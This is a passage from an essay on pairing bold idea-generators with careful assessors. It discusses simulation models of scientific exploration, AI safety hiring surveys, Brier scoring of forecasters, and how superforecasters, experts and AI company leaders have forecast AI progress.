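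In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated different kinds of scientists moving around a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents a way of researching a topic, and its height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is mostly flat, with two hills. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them. A group of 200 followers found both peaks in only 12% of runs. Mavericks alone did far better, and adding a few of them to a group of followers seemed to help the followers explore more. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture is ideal in many areas of research.

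In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) examined the code and found that much of this result came from a programming error. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the program also let them move to one of equal height. On flat ground, a follower would move back and forth between the same two squares forever.

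With the error fixed, 100 followers explored 23% of the important squares on their own, and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The whole group still did better with the mavericks, but only because the mavericks explored squares themselves. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) instead criticizes implausible modelling choices, and builds another model in which dividing the labour brings a qualified benefit.

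None of this tests Gooen's proposal directly. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, research uses no resources, and a scientist who visits a square always learns the truth about it. The mavericks are original but never wrong, so an assessor would have no errors to catch.

### Effective altruism and AI safety research

Replying to Gooen, the reader konrad worried that disagreeables and assessors would drive each other away. He speculated that communities that value calibration punish overconfidence, so disagreeables lose status, feel misunderstood and become "poisonous", while the assessors who remain grow more conservative. The most successful people of each type then build separate communities, which become more extreme. He also thought that accurate forecasts can discourage attempts at change, because it is harder to organise people around an outcome that everyone knows is unlikely. He wanted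 effective altruists to let more people explore and fail while still making a living, so that the community could learn from their failures.

Gooen suggested that venture capitalists are assessors who have learned to work with disagreeables. He imagined an investor thinking that a founder seems slightly insane, but nobody else is crazy enough to start a company in this area and "the downside for us is limited". An investor can lose only the money put in, while a success may return many times as much, and customers eventually show whether the idea works by buying the product or not. A community that adopts a bad idea has no such limit on its losses, so it is safer to copy investors when funding a small project than when changing shared beliefs.

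Another writer on the EA Forum argued in late 2025 that effective altruists who go wrong usually do so by being too iconoclastic. The writer compared expert opinion to the stock market, which is often wrong but still very hard to beat. Supporting even one unpopular view properly takes a lot of research, so people who hold many can't have done it for all of them. The writer recommended publishing in academic journals, where people outside the movement would check the arguments. A commenter replied that many of the most published authors on global catastrophic risks already have links to effective altruism.

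This complaint and konrad's could both be correct. A community can be too quick to reject what outside experts believe and also make it too hard for its own members to question its beliefs.

Interviews in AI safety provide some evidence about which kinds of people research groups want. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, interviewed 31 people in the field in early 2024. In their report, yams, Jones and colleagues describe three types of researcher. Connectors develop new research directions, Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. The split between starting a direction and testing it is similar to Gooen's, although Connectors also design experiments and Iterators can develop good ideas of their own.

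Few organisations wanted more Connectors. Most small ones already had a founder with a vision and needed people to carry it out, and funders preferred proposals within a few established directions. One interviewee said there were many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. MATS and similar programmes were also getting many applications from aspiring Connectors. To employers, who had their own ideas to pursue, the field seemed to have plenty of ideas but too few people to test them.

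Several interviewees also felt that people with research vision tend to be less willing to compromise. This resembles Gooen's impression that original people are disagreeable, but it could be another case of Berkson's paradox if candidates get noticed for either vision or teamwork.

In 23 more interviews that MATS Research carried out in late 2025, organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, also describes demand starting to shift as AI coding agents improve. Such a shift would move the field closer to Alexander's picture, in which tests take little effort and good ideas are scarce.

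But a group still needs judgement when experiments are easy to run. The same interviewees reported that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code, while senior ones notice and correct the problems. They also considered research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

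Good Connectors are also hard to recognise. Employers could identify good Iterators from their publications and timed coding tests, according to yams and colleagues, but the most widely accepted way to identify a good Connector was for several experts to talk with the person, usually over weeks. Even that may be too short, since MATS Research reports that a three-month fellowship is often not enough to distinguish a truly independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some organisations nevertheless wanted four-week trials, because they could then screen four or five times as many people.

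## How to recognise good judgement, and how good judges did on AI

A group that wants assessors to review its disagreeables' ideas must first identify the assessors. As Gooen warned, how people sound is a poor guide.

Suppose someone asks three people whether a start-up will survive the year. The first has a theory about the whole industry and is certain the company will fail. The second has read the accounts and spoken to customers, and puts the chance at 50%. The third has never heard of the company and also says 50%. The first answer is the most memorable, and a listener can't tell which of the other two took weeks of work. Gooen pointed to a set of interviews with superforecasters and admitted that he could easily have overlooked these people if he had heard them only briefly.

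Credentials aren't enough to identify people with good judgement. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected geopolitical analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next (recounted by the economics writer Tim Harford in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). Some of them had to be wrong, and their qualifications didn't show which ones. A record of many past forecasts can help, because luck and eloquence matter less as the record grows.

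### Scoring a series of forecasts

Averaging the Brier score over the number of questions, N, makes records of different lengths comparable:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

In the table, three forecasters predict the same ten events, five of which happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Sum of squared gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsure | 50% for all ten | 10 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
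| Discerning | 80% for five events, four of which happen; 20% for the other five, one of which happens | 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Discerning but overconfident | 100% for the first five and 0% for the other five | 8 × 0 + 2 × 1 | 0.20 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The third knows as much as the second but scores worse because they exaggerate. The third still beats the first, who never commits, and a listener who had seen the third's record could treat "certain" as 80% and learn as much as from the second.

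Ten events are too few to judge a forecaster by. Even if the second forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, there is about a 12% chance of four or more misses out of ten, which would give a worse score than always saying 50%. Over 100 independent events, the same forecaster would almost never score that badly.

### Records for intellectuals

A year before his essay on disagreeables and assessors, Gooen asked *Can we hold intellectuals to similar public standards as athletes?* Anyone can look up statistics on how good the basketball player LeBron James is, but Gooen didn't know how to find out how far to trust the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Checking the claims in most of Haidt's work, or learning enough psychology to follow the critics, would take a lot of time. The quicker options were citation counts, the "Reception" section on Wikipedia, his friends' opinions and his own gut feeling.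 Ideally, he wanted separate ratings for different subjects and periods, since someone can be reliable on psychology and simplistic on philosophy. He also worried that intellectuals have less reason to do careful work, and more reason to look impressive, if the public can't tell who is good.

Readers on LessWrong objected that sports have fixed rules and clear winners, while much intellectual work consists of questioning accepted concepts and proposing new ones. If someone built a theory that let other people predict well, those people would get the credit. Other readers expected intellectuals to game whatever statistic their careers depended on, as already happens with citation counts. It was also unclear who would pay for the statistics. Baseball teams use good statistics because they help them win games, but it is hard to see who would earn as much from knowing which essayists are reliable.

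Gooen replied that baseball's analysts took decades to develop good statistics, and that societies already assess doctors, engineers and students with imperfect measures. He wanted to start with human reviews and add objective measures where they existed. He later called the post "a bit over-rated" because it was ranty and contained little factual evidence.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and good questions

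A forecasting score covers only claims that someone has turned into a question with a deadline and a clear answer. Gooen gives "Everyone is just signaling all the time" as an example of what a disagreeable might say. It could be an important insight or nonsense, but it has no deadline or clear answer, so it can't be scored. The score also doesn't measure originality, since someone who copies a good forecast gets the same result as the person who worked it out. This is one reason to keep a separate score for good ideas, as Garrabrant proposed.

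Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many viewpoints. When he compared experts' predictions with later events, the foxes forecast better. Gooen's essay reminded one reader of this distinction, and assessors do sound like foxes. Disagreeables resemble hedgehogs less closely, because a hedgehog can be polite and can spend a career defending somebody else's idea. Gooen's "bulldogs", who have one or two ideas, are more like hedgehogs than disagreeables are.

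The same reader remembered Tetlock writing that hedgehogs are good at coming up with questions to forecast. If so, hedgehogs would be useful in a way their scores don't measure, much like Gooen's disagreeables. Tetlock did suggest something like this in *Superforecasting* (2015, with Dan Gardner), but as a guess. Ordinary tournament results can't confirm it, because the organisers write the questions. A researcher could test it by having hedgehogs and foxes write questions, then asking judges who don't know who wrote each one to rate how useful the answers turned out to be.

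### Superforecasters and experts on AI

Gooen listed superforecasters among his assessors. In the past few years they have made many dated forecasts about AI, which show how far good judgement in one area carries over to another.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted risks to humanity and related trends. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these questions concerned AI: scores on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did far better than the forecasters expected on all four. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average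 probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

If these four are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, superforecasters get a Brier score of about 0.82 and experts about 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. But all four results depended on how fast AI systems were improving in general, so the forecasts were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

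Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, but superforecasters were closer. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps superforecasters expected less change in every field, which helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. That habit would help them in geopolitics, where most feared wars and coups don't happen in any given year. A simple formula that extended existing trends was at least as accurate as the typical individual in either group.

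Experts have not always predicted AI progress more accurately than forecasters. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021 underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and experts underestimated it even more.

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. A commenter noted that this meant five problems out of 15, so solving a handful of problems was enough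 to match five years of expected progress. When experts and superforecasters disagreed in that survey, experts usually predicted more progress.

By spring 2026 the difference had shrunk, and on some questions it had reversed. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale twice, nine months apart. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also gives the panel's forecasts for when AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters had started out too low but revised their forecasts more than the experts.

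### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and its effects, was blunter in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

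Todd compared his own predictions with other people's forecasts and with what happened. He made his predictions in a March 2025 article and as a member of LEAP from August 2025. The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and annualised revenue is a company's current revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
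| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

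This review covers only selected questions and doesn't give a Brier score for each group, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that nearly everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Todd attributed his errors partly to misreading the trends. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he had assumed that progress would slow about halfway back to the older rate. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points would see the first step as a gain of two points and expect a score of 10% to rise next to 12%, not 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

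AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium problem the month before, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Expertise didn't help much on what was perhaps the biggest surprise of the period. Many of the sceptics had reasoned that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Arguments from past frequency work well as long as the solvers stay the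 same. Some also gave low numbers because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which has nothing to do with AI's ability.

People who already expected rapid progress did better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, half of whom thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high on a programming one (88%, against 80.9%). They also expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Within this group, those who expected such machines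 by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later.

### Company leaders and other bold forecasters

Todd thought anyone would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever company leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. This seems to fit poorly with Gooen's scheme, which counts tech founders among the disagreeables.

The leaders did badly by a stricter standard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, checks well-known predictions against their deadlines. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed, including claims by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The two assessments are compatible, because a prediction that something will happen within six months fails if it takes nine, but may still be closer than a forecast of five years. The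 site also sets out to collect the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most.

Company leaders also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, since it attracts investors and staff. For this reason, a reader of Todd's March 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that their statements should be treated as weak evidence, and noted that surveys of experts and superforecasters gave much later dates. Those dates now look too late, but the objection is still reasonable. An executive who would predict rapid progress regardless of the evidence will look wise whenever progress is rapid. The self-driving car industry was extremely optimistic between 2017 and 2022, and one of its leading companies, Cruise, later shut down. Leaders may also know about unreleased systems, which would make them better informed about AI but not better judges of other subjects.

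Measuring these leaders' calibration would take many forecasts from each of them with probabilities attached, not just close estimates of one fast-moving trend. Their public statements rarely include probabilities. Superforecasters do give probabilities, which is why their mistakes on AI are so easy to see.

A bold thinker can make checking easier by writing down dated numbers. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its writers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised this to about 75%. The result depended on how they averaged, and the median across individual predictions was 84%. They were grading their own work, but anyone can check the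 numbers. According to Todd, even this scenario was too cautious about money, because it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### How far a record carries

Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and how likely people thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The scores so far are therefore little help in deciding whose forecasts about the end of the century to believe.

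The same uncertainty now applies to AI forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark of forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far lean towards short time horizons, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with these systems. In November, Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so AI forecasters could greatly shorten the wait that Gooen complained of, at least for ideas that someone can turn into such questions. Alexander thinks researchers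 now need to find out how AI's skill declines on less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.
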